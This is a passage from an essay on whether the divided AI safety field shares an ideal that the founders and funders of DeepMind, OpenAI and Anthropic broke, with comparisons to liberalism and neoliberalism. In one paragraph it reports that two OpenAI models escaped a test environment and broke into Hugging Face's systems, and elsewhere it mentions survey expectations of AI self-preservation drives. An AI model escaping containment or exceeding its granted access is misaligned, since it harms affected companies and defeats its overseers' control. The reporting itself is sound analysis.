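He is concerned with practices that treat some members unjustly and also prevent them from taking an equal part in deciding what the practice is for. A traditional family may see itself as supporting everyone according to their needs, although the men get much more of the support. If the women cannot make their objections count, the family may appear to work well by its own standards. Sometimes the people who lose out know what is wrong, but others dismiss what they say. In other cases they lack the facts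 or the concepts to explain it. Either way, the group never recognizes their problems as faults in the practice.

The labs' opponents are not oppressed in Stahl's sense, which requires that people face unusually serious consequences if they try to leave or change an unjust practice. These opponents publish widely and can quit the field. But some people inside the labs may keep quiet because they fear for their careers. One employee told Tegmark that they would have signed the 2025 statement if not for this fear. The labs also know far more than outsiders about their own models, so outsiders may find it hard to show that a lab is being careless.

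The public is in a worse position, because most of the people who would die in a catastrophe have no part in deciding what carefulness requires, and they cannot escape the risk by leaving AI safety, since they never joined it. It is unclear whether they count as members of the practice. If they do not, a critic who relies only on how members treat one another will miss the objections of nearly everyone affected.

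Stahl argues that if one group had sole authority to decide what a norm required, it could never be mistaken about the norm, and others could no longer treat it as one. If Anthropic alone decided what counted as careful, for example, it could not fail to be careful, and its carefulness would mean nothing to anyone else. Labs can therefore claim to follow a shared norm only if other people have some authority to tell them that they have broken it.

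This still doesn't settle what the norm requires when people disagree. Stahl suggests asking what the excluded members would object to if they could take part on fair terms. He admits that this is circular, because the critic needs a standard to decide which terms are fair. He also suggests that critics openly side with the people whose views the practice has pushed aside. A critic could take up the view that nobody should build superintelligence, and explain how people with money and jobs to offer came to overshadow it. This would still be immanent critique, because the view comes from within AI safety. But the critic would no longer speak for the field as a whole, and the founders of the labs could reply that they had never shared that view.

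## What the factions and funders said when the labs were founded

The objection from division holds only if the factions already disagreed when the labs began. People who now oppose a lab but welcomed it at the time can say they have changed their minds, but not that only their opponents welcomed it. Statements from the time are better evidence than memories, because nearly everyone involved now has a reason to remember having doubts or having none. But people did not always publish what they thought, so later accounts matter too.

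### DeepMind, 2010

Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's three founders, finished a doctoral thesis on superintelligence in 2008, two years before the company was founded. In 2011, he answered a questionnaire about the risks of AI for readers of LessWrong. He ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen, and gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028. He said the chance of badly designed AI wiping out humanity within about a year of human-level AI might be 5% or might be 50%, and that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

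One question in the questionnaire was whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably friendly before they tried to build it. Legg saw a chicken-and-egg problem, because nobody agreed on what intelligence was or how a human-level machine would work. He therefore expected purely abstract research on its safety to be very shaky. One reader replied that researchers could study possible designs and check their safety without trying to build one, and Amodei and his critics still have much the same argument.

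Legg could found a lab without contradicting his own views, because he thought people had to learn how such machines worked before they could make them safe. But he does not fit a division between people who warn and people who build, because he did both at the first of the three labs.

Yudkowsky's introduction of Hassabis to Thiel is the best-known link between DeepMind and the organisation that became MIRI, but it doesn't show what Yudkowsky thought of the company in 2010, and neither do two later accounts. A former MIRI researcher recalled hearing from Yudkowsky and Soares that DeepMind would not stop dangerous research even if someone gave it good reasons to. Yudkowsky did not remember saying this, and said he generally thought Hassabis understood the problem better than many people did.

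Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who made a fortune from Skype, was sceptical about the danger of AI until he talked to Yudkowsky for four hours at an airport restaurant in March 2009, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*. In August 2011 he told a conference in Copenhagen that he feared machines superior to humans would wipe us out, as an attendee reported in *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011). Tallinn invested in DeepMind and joined its board. He has since pointed out that he did not take part in its first funding round. His fund invested in the second and third, and ended up with about 1% of the company.

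None of these accounts mentions anyone in AI safety objecting in 2010 that people worried about AI should not run a lab. DeepMind had no safety-minded rival then, and a single careful company might have seemed the best way to avoid a race. In his 2022 essay, Alexander guessed that DeepMind had hoped to gather the talent under safety-conscious leaders who could take their time checking everything. Hassabis remembers a simpler pitch to investors, that DeepMind would solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. McDowell (2026) reports that Hassabis thinks the broad arcs of this plan have gone "unbelievably well".

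Pointing out that AI safety is a divided field therefore does little to defend the people who helped DeepMind early on. A better defence of Yudkowsky is that he only came to oppose building superintelligence later.

### OpenAI, 2015

Musk's fear of AI explains why he wanted to act, but not why he thought another lab would help. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, a LessWrong post written soon after Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant, quotes an account of an earlier conversation between Musk and Hassabis. Musk said people needed a colony on Mars partly as a refuge in case AI turned on humanity. Hassabis, amused, replied that AI would follow them there.

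When OpenAI launched in December 2015, its founders said they were worried about concentrated power. *Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander, 2015) quotes an interview in which Musk said that many AIs would probably be better than a few. Altman added that they did not want a single entity a million times more powerful than any human. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) reports that OpenAI's website promised to distribute AI as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". It also lists Thiel, who had backed DeepMind, among the backers of this new competitor.

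If the founders' ideal was to spread power, starting a competitor was an obvious way to follow it. OpenAI first promised to step aside for a safer rival in its 2018 Charter. A critic who accuses the founders of violating an ideal against racing therefore needs evidence that they held it in 2015, and their statements at the launch suggest they were worried about something else.

MIRI welcomed OpenAI at once. In *OpenAI and other news* (2015), Soares, who then ran MIRI, wrote that he had been talking to Altman and Brockman while they assembled their team and looked forward to working with them. He was excited to see OpenAI enter the field and optimistic that it would produce promising alignment research as well as more capable AI.

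In November 2021 Soares crossed out this last sentence and added a correction. As far as he could remember, he had felt "some cautious optimism plus a bunch of pessimism" but had written only from the optimism. He had also meant that OpenAI would mainly make AI more capable and that he hoped it would do a good amount of alignment research too, but readers could have thought he was hoping for both.

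The correction relies on Soares's memory of feelings from six years earlier, and by 2021 many people in AI safety had turned against OpenAI. But he had little to gain from admitting that he had misled his readers. If he remembers correctly, MIRI was less enthusiastic than it appeared, but its public welcome of OpenAI could still reassure people who worried about AI.

Alexander published his doubts six days after the launch. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who would test an AI until it was safe, and Dr. Amoral, who only wanted to finish first. Dr. Amoral would win a fair race because skipping the tests saves time. The hope had been that all the best researchers would join Dr. Good. But if Dr. Good published his work, Dr. Amoral could download it and turn the AI on, so the timing would be up to the most careless person in the world.

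Alexander thought openness made sense if AI improved slowly and people could easily control it, since many people would then have machines of similar power. But if AI jumped from the level of a cow to far beyond human ability within weeks, he thought, nobody would have time to use one machine to restrain another. He considered the dangers that openness might prevent, including a world ruled by Google, mild compared with extinction.

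Despite this, Alexander did not oppose OpenAI outright. He knew some of its backers had read Bostrom and took the risk seriously, and his biggest hope was that they knew something he didn't. He suspected that competition was already so intense that they were acting out of desperation. The Future of Life Institute, Tegmark's organisation, republished Alexander's essay that December. It had therefore circulated the main objection to OpenAI's openness well before Tegmark praised the lab's founding in *Life 3.0*.

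Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, accepted part of the objection. In an early 2016 email quoted by Willison (2024), he agreed that publishing everything could help someone unscrupulous build an unsafe AI, if AI improved suddenly and safe AI was harder to build. He thought sharing everything was right for the time being because it helped with recruitment, but that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. Altman had said publicly that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. The gap between this promise and Sutskever's plan is a better basis for an internal critique of OpenAI than its decision to compete with DeepMind.

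Others looked for a middle position. *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016) summarises Bostrom's paper on openness. He thought developers should probably be open about their strategy, such as their goals and forecasts. He thought openness about technical work was good in the short term but could later make a race worse. Krakovna suggested sharing the code that defines what an AI is trying to achieve and withholding the code that makes it good at achieving it, so that outsiders could check the AI's goals without being able to copy it.

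Krakovna wrote in 2016 that the AI safety community disagreed about openness, so the field was already divided. But people then disagreed mostly about what a lab should publish, while today's factions disagree about whether anyone should build superintelligence. A person's view on the first question does not reveal their view on the second. Someone who shared Alexander's fears about openness could have joined OpenAI to argue for more secrecy, or could have wanted it shut down.

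*OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argued that DeepMind's comfortable lead had given it time to check its work, and that a credible competitor would make DeepMind more dangerous, however dangerous it already was. The writer had discussed OpenAI with many people in the AI risk community. They often tried to make the best case for it, but none would say that they themselves thought OpenAI as conceived was a good idea.

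Tegmark said at about the same time that OpenAI's creation was good news, so the writer had evidently not heard from everyone. Even if most people in the field privately agreed with the post, those who worked at OpenAI were not necessarily inconsistent, because people can think a company should never have been founded and still think careful employees make it safer. Paul Christiano, the writer's former housemate, was doing safety research at OpenAI.

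Yudkowsky's condemnation became much harsher. By 2021 he was writing that OpenAI's launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival", and that anything else its participants had done was a rounding error by comparison. According to The Spectator's *The end is nigh*, Altman has credited Yudkowsky as "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. Altman said this after the two had become opponents, and he was describing Yudkowsky's influence, not his approval.

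Public statements may also understate how many people had doubts. A researcher who left OpenAI for DeepMind in 2019 said two years later that people with inside experience and a bad impression of OpenAI felt constrained in what they could say. Those who, like this researcher, had moved to a competitor also had a conflict of interest.

### Anthropic, 2021

Anthropic (2021) announced in May that it had raised $124 million in a round led by Tallinn. The other investors included Moskovitz, whose fortune supports Open Philanthropy, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research.

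In the announcement, Anthropic promised research on making large AI systems easier to steer and understand. Amodei also said that the company's goal was to make advances that would "let us build more capable, general, and reliable AI systems", and then to deploy those systems. He expected to concentrate on research at first, but he did not promise to stay behind other labs. An investor who read this could not reasonably have thought Anthropic was a purely defensive project.

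Anthropic did not publish its investors' reasons, but Tallinn gave his to Semafor in April 2023, by which time he had invested more than $100 million in over 100 start-ups. He said he had wanted to "displace money that doesn't care". He invested in Anthropic despite being of two minds about it, because it was great to have a lab focused on safety but "this is proliferation", meaning that another lab might speed up the race.

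Tallinn's two thoughts are somewhat at odds. If careless investors would have funded Anthropic without him, his money created no extra competitor and may have given him some influence over safety. Otherwise, he displaced nobody and helped to add a lab. Schmidt's participation suggests that Amodei had other possible funders, but a lead investor often helps to attract the rest. Whether Anthropic would have been funded without Tallinn matters for judging his investment, though he could have expected a safety-focused lab to do more good than harm in either case.

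People around MIRI also had a part in this founding. Tallinn, who had met Amodei through MIRI, did not want a board seat himself. He argued for giving one to Luke Muehlhauser, who had run MIRI before moving to Open Philanthropy, because he wanted someone who would represent his worries. Tallinn had also considered funding OpenAI. He offered to support its safety research and met its staff regularly, but did not give it money.

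Despite his doubts, Tallinn invested again. Anthropic lists him among the investors in its next round, which Bankman-Fried led. By 2023 he thought his strategy had failed. He was disappointed that Anthropic and other labs he had funded had not signed that year's open letter calling for a six-month pause. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark replied that the company had a policy of not signing petitions. Tallinn still considered Anthropic far more careful than its rivals but was no longer sure anyone should be doing such work. He wanted governments to limit the computing power developers could use to train new models. Longterm Wiki lists him as a signatory of both the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement against superintelligence.

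If Tallinn's memory is accurate, he weighed a harm against a benefit in 2021 and later decided that the bet had failed, which makes it a mistake rather than a contradiction. But he cannot defend himself by saying that one faction feared the race and another funded it, because he did both.

The field does not seem to have opposed Anthropic much at first. The critic who calls its founders moderate accelerationists recalls broad support from the safety community, with prominent figures encouraging engineers to apply. This critic argues that the support was a mistake, and so has some reason to emphasise it. By the summer of 2022, Alexander was reporting that well-informed people disagreed about whether Anthropic had already become what it was meant to prevent.

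### Who changed their minds

The table shows what six people thought and did when a lab began, alongside their more recent views. The hard cases for the objection from division are people who had misgivings about a lab at the time but helped it anyway.

| Person and lab | View then | Action then | View in 2025 or 2026 | Hard case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, DeepMind | Unclear | Introduced Hassabis to Thiel | Wants AI development shut down | Unclear |
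| Musk, OpenAI | Feared AI, but thought many AIs safer than a few | Co-founded it | Agreed with Amodei's call to slow down | No |
| Soares, OpenAI | Hopeful in public, more pessimistic in private | Welcomed it on MIRI's behalf | Says lab leaders are not doing all they should to change the situation | Yes |
| Alexander, OpenAI | Thought its openness too risky, but hoped its founders knew better | Criticised it in public | Supports a pause in theory, but thinks things would be worse without Anthropic | No |
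| Tegmark, OpenAI | Thought it was good news | Praised it in a book | Wants a ban on superintelligence until it is safe and the public supports it | No |
| Tallinn, Anthropic | Liked its focus on safety, but feared proliferation | Led its first announced funding round | Signed the 2025 statement calling for that ban | Yes |

Both clear hard cases depend on what Soares and Tallinn later said about their own feelings. Their help also differed, since Anthropic could spend Tallinn's money, but nobody knows whether Soares's welcome persuaded any researchers to join OpenAI.

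Nobody in the table opposed a lab from the start, refused to help it and still opposes it. Such people existed, but well-known examples are hard to find. When OpenAI launched, one LessWrong reader compared its plan to preventing biological attacks by giving everyone biological weapons. In response, the reader raised their quarterly donation to MIRI by 5% of their income, although MIRI had just welcomed OpenAI.

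Most of these people came to oppose the labs later. This weakens the claim that the labs were always another faction's project, but it doesn't show that anyone betrayed an ideal. Tegmark, for example, praised a nonprofit that promised to benefit humanity and now opposes a race among much more powerful companies. His praise in 2017 may have been naive without being inconsistent with his current view.

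### Interviews, a survey and a petition

*Big Picture AI Safety* interviewed 17 people between March 2023 and February 2024, before the arguments of 2026 but long after the labs had begun to compete. Five of them thought that the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind was probably bad. One thought OpenAI might be good overall, because ChatGPT had given the world experience of AI and made politicians pay attention. Three complained that the field was too close to the companies. Three thought that campaigning for a pause was bad, and one supported it.

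The other 12 did not necessarily approve of the labs, because the interviewer did not raise every topic with everyone and counted only those who brought up a view. The interviewer also looked for a variety of opinions, so the sample cannot show how common each one was. The interviews establish that experienced people in AI safety disagreed about the labs by 2023, but not what the same people thought in 2015.

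For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed a survey to a wider group of 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a major machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. Their beliefs fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that they could switch off if it misbehaved. The other expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation, and worried more about catastrophe.

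This division mostly separates people who worry about catastrophe from people who don't. It is weak evidence about divisions within AI safety, because only 9.3% of respondents, about ten people at most, worked in that field. The average scores Field gives for them are consistent with only seven answers per question. Most of the safety researchers came through a single fellowship programme in Cambridge.

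Field also asked when people should build AGI, which he defined as AI better at science, technology, engineering and mathematics than the best human scientists. The safety researchers mostly chose "eventually, but not soon" over never, soon or as fast as possible. If those researchers were representative, their answers would suggest that few people in the field want a permanent ban. But a campaigner for a long pause could choose the same answer as a lab employee who wants more time for testing. The question also did not cover whether a careful person should work at a lab in the meantime.

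Clark reports that in a more recent petition, from 2026, about 1,337 lab employees asked the American government to help them pace AI progress, including senior staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The petition shows that many people who work at the labs also want AI to advance more slowly. It doesn't show what share of employees agreed, and some who signed may have wanted to slow their competitors more than themselves.

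## Whether the factions share an ideal definite enough to be broken

Nearly everyone in AI safety agrees that AI should go well. Yudkowsky can campaign to shut the labs down and Amodei can run one, both for the sake of this ideal, so it is hard to name anything either of them does that contradicts it. Every frontier lab has broken a more definite ideal, such as that nobody should build frontier systems, but the labs' founders never accepted it. A critic who wants to charge the whole field therefore lacks an ideal that is both shared by everyone and definite enough to break. Walzer's method needs a single normative foundation, so a critic who used it would have only the vague, shared ideals to appeal to.

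Definite ideals can be widely shared. Surgeons disagree about many things, but they all accept that nobody should operate drunk. In AI safety, however, people who draft joint statements have had to choose between saying something definite and collecting signatures. The lab employees who signed the July 2026 petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, wanted tools for slowing AI development but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Soares complained that the wording was too soft, and would have written that society may need the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, preferred Soares's version but supported the softer one because he thought the word "stop" would have lost many signatures. He was probably right, since Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to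 many of the signers, told Nolan (2026), for *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that they did not want a pause.

Four earlier declarations show how much the factions were willing to agree on.

### The Asilomar Principles, 2017

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute invited academics and industry leaders to Asilomar, in California, to find out whether they shared a vision for AI. They were a mixed group. Alexander describes sharing a car from the airport with two computer science professors, the inventor of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and a UN chemical weapons inspector (*Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI*, 2017). The group produced 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of participants, according to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017).

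Hassabis and Musk signed the Asilomar AI Principles, and research leaders at OpenAI, Facebook and Apple endorsed them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018). Founders of two frontier labs therefore accepted the same text as the institute, which now campaigns against superintelligence. Blue and Hogan, in *Getting democracy wrong*, think the principles need critical examination and note that many signatories were wealthy and powerful.

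Most of the principles in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) are too vague to break. One is that people should develop superintelligence only "for the benefit of all humanity rather than one state or organization". Every lab says it is doing that. Another is that efforts to reduce a risk should match its expected impact, so a signer who thinks the risk is small can do very little about it and still comply. Some signers did not share the worry behind the principles. The computer scientist Dan Weld agreed that nobody should make strong assumptions about the limits of future AI, but the principle on this bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was coming soon. He was much more worried about job losses.

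The race-avoidance principle is more definite: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." A team would break it by skipping a safety test to beat a rival or refusing to work with other teams on standards, but founding another lab would not break it.

*Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017) quotes Musk as saying, within months of the conference, that companies "kind of have to race" because their competitors would otherwise crush them. Racing is compatible with the principle as long as the companies don't cut corners. The psychologist Joshua Greene told Conn that cutting corners on safety was selfish, and that the only reason to do it was to get most of the benefits of winning. But a founder who thinks a rival would cause a catastrophe has an unselfish reason to hurry, so Greene's criticism applies better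 to an ordinary company than to the people who started labs out of fear.

### The pause letter, March 2023

In *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute complained that the labs were not following the Asilomar principle that people should manage advanced AI with care and resources to match its importance. It also cited OpenAI's statement that at some point it might be important for the most advanced developers to agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power behind new models. "That point is now," the institute replied. These internal critiques show the trouble with vague ideals. OpenAI had not said when the point would come, so it could answer that it had not come yet.

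The Future of Life Institute's own demand was definite enough to be broken. It called on all labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, so a lab that went on training such a system would break the demand. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested judging a system's power by the computation used to train it, and said that other research could continue.

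Tallinn signed the letter calling for a pause, as did the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and more than 31,000 other people. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not, although The Decoder found three DeepMind researchers among the signatories. Silicon Valley ignored the letter, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025). But the companies that carried on training didn't break a promise, because they had never agreed to pause.

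Musk is a harder case because he signed the letter. AISafety.info, a website run by specialists and volunteers, notes in *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* that he had just founded an AI company, xAI, and had not yet announced it. A company that young may well not have trained anything more powerful than GPT-4 within six months, so Musk may have kept to the letter's exact terms. But the letter also called for "stepping back from the dangerous race", which he was about to enter. That charge against Musk is strong, but it doesn't extend to Tallinn or Bengio.

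Refusing to sign a letter is weaker evidence of disagreement than it looks. Anthropic said it refused because it had a policy of not signing petitions, though Amodei signed the next letter about two months later, perhaps as an individual.

### The extinction statement, May 2023

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed this time, as did Legg, Sutskever and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit that published the statement. Meta's leaders had not signed when the nonprofit issued its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

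It is not clear what a signer would have to do to break this commitment. Dismissing the danger later, or fighting every attempt to reduce it, would probably break the commitment, but building a frontier model would not if the signer thought the world needed careful developers. The comparisons with pandemics and nuclear war don't help the critic either. Some virologists make viruses more dangerous in order to learn how to stop them, and governments keep nuclear weapons to deter others from using theirs. Opponents think these practices make a disaster more likely, but both sides would agree that preventing one should be a priority.

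Some signatories went on to start or join new labs. According to *AI Safety and Alignment*, Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence, whose only planned product is a safe superintelligence. John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder who signed, is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, a newer AI company. Neither contradicted the statement, which committed them to a priority and left open how to pursue it. Sutskever also signed the 2026 petition, according to Willison. He could call for less risk, found another competitor and then ask for the means to slow all competitors down without contradicting himself.

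### The superintelligence statement, October 2025

The 2025 statement went much further. Its signers called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was "broad scientific consensus" on its safety and "strong public buy-in". More than 134,000 people have signed it, including Bengio, Russell and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. No head of an American frontier lab has signed, but SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that two current employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had.

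A signer would clearly break this commitment by lobbying against such a prohibition or by trying to build superintelligence before the two conditions were met. It is less clear whether an employee who signs and then goes back to work has broken it, since they may be working on safety or waiting for a law that also binds their company's rivals.

The signers also described the demand in different ways. The announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence* (Hardin, 2026), quotes Tegmark as saying that experts want to ban the race to superintelligence. It quotes Russell as saying that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and merely required adequate safety measures. A lab that met a demanding safety standard might satisfy Russell but not Tegmark.

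*AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)* tries to show that the lab heads already accept this ideal. Musk, Hassabis and Amodei have all said that they would slow down if they could, or that they wish they had more time, and the post argues that these remarks differ little from the statement. But someone can want a few more years to build superintelligence safely without wanting a prohibition that the public could keep in force for decades. The post is more persuasive when it criticizes the lab heads for insisting that coordination is impossible, a belief that is convenient for them because they would have to change what they do if coordination were possible.

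The lab heads signed the 2023 statement that restricted nobody. They did not sign the two declarations that would have restricted them, except for Musk, who signed the one in March 2023. On this evidence, an ideal can be shared by all the factions or definite enough to be broken, but not both.

### Whether race avoidance escapes the dilemma

Avoiding a race is the best candidate for an ideal that is both shared and definite. Lab founders and campaigners accepted it in 2017, and OpenAI wrote its fear of a race into its Charter a year later. In 2026, people at rival labs said much the same. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a comment on the petition that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". The number of Gao's colleagues who agree is unknown. According to a count quoted by Mowshowitz, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's signed the petition, but many of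 the others may never have considered it.

The 2017 wording of race avoidance is definite enough to support a charge of cutting corners if there are standards to compare a lab's conduct with. There were few in 2017, but the labs have since written safety policies. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan reports that several outside experts thought this might have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's policy, at which the company had pledged to pause development until it had better controls. OpenAI had not confirmed that the threshold was crossed. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. A critic could check whether the pause lasted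 until the controls were ready and, if it did not, accuse OpenAI of breaking its own rule.

The other half of the principle, active cooperation, is harder to enforce because no team can cooperate alone, so each can blame the others. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who signed the 2026 petition, also warned that a coordinated slowdown would raise antitrust problems, since the law restricts agreements between competitors. In September 2026 the legislators behind three state AI safety laws made a more exact demand. Their letter, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), called on all frontier labs to immediately set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing development. A lab that joined such a framework and then ignored it would have broken a definite promise. Until a lab joins, it can say that it never accepted the legislators' demand.

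So race avoidance partly escapes the dilemma, but it does not support the charge critics most want to bring, that founding a lab was itself a violation. A lab violates the principle if it cuts corners, whoever founded it. Founding one would also be a violation if "avoid a race" meant "do not add a competitor", but Hassabis and Musk did not sign that in 2017, and OpenAI was itself a new competitor when its researchers endorsed the principle. Campaigners who never ran a lab have not broken the principle on either reading. The factions share a standard for judging the labs, and any lab that breaks it is at fault for doing so.

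### Sharing an end and disagreeing about the means

People who share an aim can act on it in opposite ways. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, while Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, stayed, though both wanted to prevent AI from killing everyone. According to Fortune (2026), Hubinger publicly confirmed that Anthropic staff earnestly believe AI could do so. He put the chance above 10% within the next decade and added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

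Other, more fundamental disagreements are about what people want. Some signers of the 2025 statement thought superintelligence unnecessary, and the actor Stephen Fry called it "a frontier too far". One OpenAI employee who signed the 2026 petition looked forward to humanity living among many superintelligences. People with such different goals could agree on every fact about the risks and still disagree about whether to build the labs.

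When people do share a goal, choosing a bad way to pursue it is a mistake, not a contradiction, unless they knew the choice would defeat the goal. Two people can also jointly defeat a shared goal that neither would have defeated alone. If one gardener waters a plant in the morning and another at night, they may kill it even though each gave it the right amount. Neither gardener was irrational, and the pair is not a group agent.

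The labs say they are in a third position, in which everyone can see that the race is dangerous but nobody can stop it alone. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better for itself by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. That description concedes more than the labs may want. Suppose that two labs care only about preventing a catastrophe, and that each thinks itself the more careful. Each might estimate the chance of a catastrophe like this:

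| | The rival slows down | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This lab slows down | 5% | 25% |
| This lab races | 10% | 20% |

If a lab's rival races, the lab should race too, because otherwise the less careful company will win. If the rival slows down, the lab should slow down as well. Neither lab wants to race against a rival that has slowed down, so this is not a prisoner's dilemma. The labs only lack a way to be sure of each other. A lab that would keep racing even if its rival slowed down must want something besides safety, such as profit, or must believe that its own victory would be safer than a joint slowdown.

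*Racing to Ruin* presents an economic model of competing AI firms that would each prefer everyone to stop but dislike being the first to stop. If firms are slow to find out that a rival has stopped, they may go on racing forever. If they find out fast enough, they always stop eventually, and how far they overshoot depends on the delay. This is only a model, but it suggests that the labs' excuse for racing depends on their being unable to check on rivals. That inability can excuse a lab for racing now, but it doesn't excuse opposing ways to check.

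The labs have asked for those means. Anthropic called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism in June 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI backed the petition the following month. If governments build a reliable way to verify a slowdown and a lab then refuses to join one, its rivals' behaviour will not be a sufficient defence.

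## How critics have drawn the boundaries of other divided traditions

Critics have accused other divided movements as a whole before AI safety, including liberalism and neoliberalism. People who usually count as liberals argued both for and against slavery, and the founders of neoliberalism disagreed about economics. To accuse either movement, critics had to decide what made people who disagreed with one another part of it, and they did not all decide this the same way.

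### Liberalism and slavery

The Italian philosopher Domenico Losurdo wrote *Liberalism: A Counter-History* to challenge the idea that liberalism stands for the freedom of every individual. *Between Liberty And Slavery* (Losurdo, 2012), his summary of the book, begins with the American statesman John C. Calhoun. Calhoun appealed to John Locke, condemned absolute government and defended the rights of minorities, but he also called slavery "a positive good". If Calhoun was a liberal, liberalism did not stand for everyone's freedom. But if his support for slavery excludes him, it is hard to see how Locke could be a liberal either, since Locke held shares in the Royal African Company, which traded in slaves, and helped to draft a constitution that gave the freemen of Carolina absolute power over their slaves.

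Two men's opinions would not be enough to convict a tradition, but Losurdo also makes the broader claim that liberty for some and bondage for others grew together. The slave population of the Americas rose from about 330,000 in 1700 to more than six million in the 1850s, which he calls the classical age of liberalism. In the mid-eighteenth century, Britain, which had already had its liberal revolution, owned more slaves than any other country.

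Liberalism and slavery could have grown at the same time by coincidence, so Losurdo also proposes a causal link. He argues that the crown had once imposed some limits on slave owners in the name of religion, such as respect for slaves' families. When property owners won their freedom from the crown, they escaped these limits, and their new assemblies passed laws that made slavery hereditary and racial. In *Domenico Losurdo interviewed about Liberalism* (2012), he adds that slaveholders in the French colony that became Haiti at first welcomed the French Revolution because they expected it to free them from the king's control. According to Jacobin's *Liberalism’s Exclusions and Expansions* (2012), this is why Losurdo sees slavery as an expression of liberal society, not just something some liberals defended.

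Losurdo's argument resembles the immanent version of the charge against AI safety, in which the ideal helps to cause the harm. It also has a similar weakness, because the cases are few and support different conclusions. Losurdo notes that Mexico abolished slavery before the United States, which he considers the more liberal country. But Britain, which he also counts as liberal, freed the slaves in its colonies thirty years before the United States freed its own. He replies that British colonists replaced the freed slaves with indentured labourers from India and China, whom one liberal author of the time called "yellow slaves".

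The obvious objection is that there were liberals on both sides. One of Losurdo's interviewers suggested that the slave revolution in Haiti had split the French liberals, but he denied it. In his view, Toussaint Louverture, who led the revolution, and the French politicians who accepted abolition were Jacobins, radicals whom liberals detested. He also says liberals did not play the decisive part in ending slavery in the British colonies or the United States.

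This answer protects the charge by excluding opponents of slavery from the liberal tradition, just as an admirer of liberalism might protect the tradition by excluding Calhoun. It also fits badly with some of Losurdo's own evidence. He says Adam Smith condemned slavery very harshly, and he quotes the Marquis de Condorcet, whom historians often count as a liberal, to show that many people at the time knew slavery was wrong.

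The philosopher Charles Mills (2012) avoids the problem by counting racial and anti-racial liberalisms, and imperial and anti-imperial ones, all as liberalisms, though he says some have been dominant and others subordinate. A critic of AI safety could likewise count both camps as part of the field and blame the one with more money and influence. But the critic could not blame that camp for breaking an ideal that only the other camp held.

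Locke died in 1704, about a century before anyone used "liberal" to name a political creed. In *What Is Liberalism?* (2014), the political theorist Duncan Bell argues that British and American writers did not generally regard him as a liberal until well into the twentieth century. During the struggles against fascism and communism, they broadened "liberalism" until many people took it to be the basic ideology of the West, and they gave it a longer history to match. Bell therefore defines liberalism as the sum of the arguments that people have classified as liberal and that other self-proclaimed liberals have recognised as such.

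If Bell is right, Losurdo's dilemma about Locke is much weaker, because Locke became the father of liberalism only when later liberals adopted him. Losurdo could answer that those liberals cannot claim Locke's reputation while disowning his investments. Losurdo's claim that self-government made slavery worse is safer, because it does not depend on what anyone called themselves.

Critics can make the same mistake about dates with AI safety. According to Krueger, people worried about extinction took up the name around 2015, five years after DeepMind began. Saying that "AI safety" backed DeepMind therefore applies a later name to a handful of people. The mistake is smaller in this case, though, because Yudkowsky personally introduced Hassabis to an investor, whereas Locke and Calhoun lived a century apart.

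### The neoliberal thought collective

The historian of economics Philip Mirowski faced almost the same objection that critics of AI safety face. Readers told him that neoliberalism did not exist, or that it was too inconsistent to be worth analysing. He replied in *The Political Movement that Dared not Speak its own Name* (Mirowski, 2014) that neoliberals disagreed about a great deal but developed their ideas together, in an organisation whose members historians can list.

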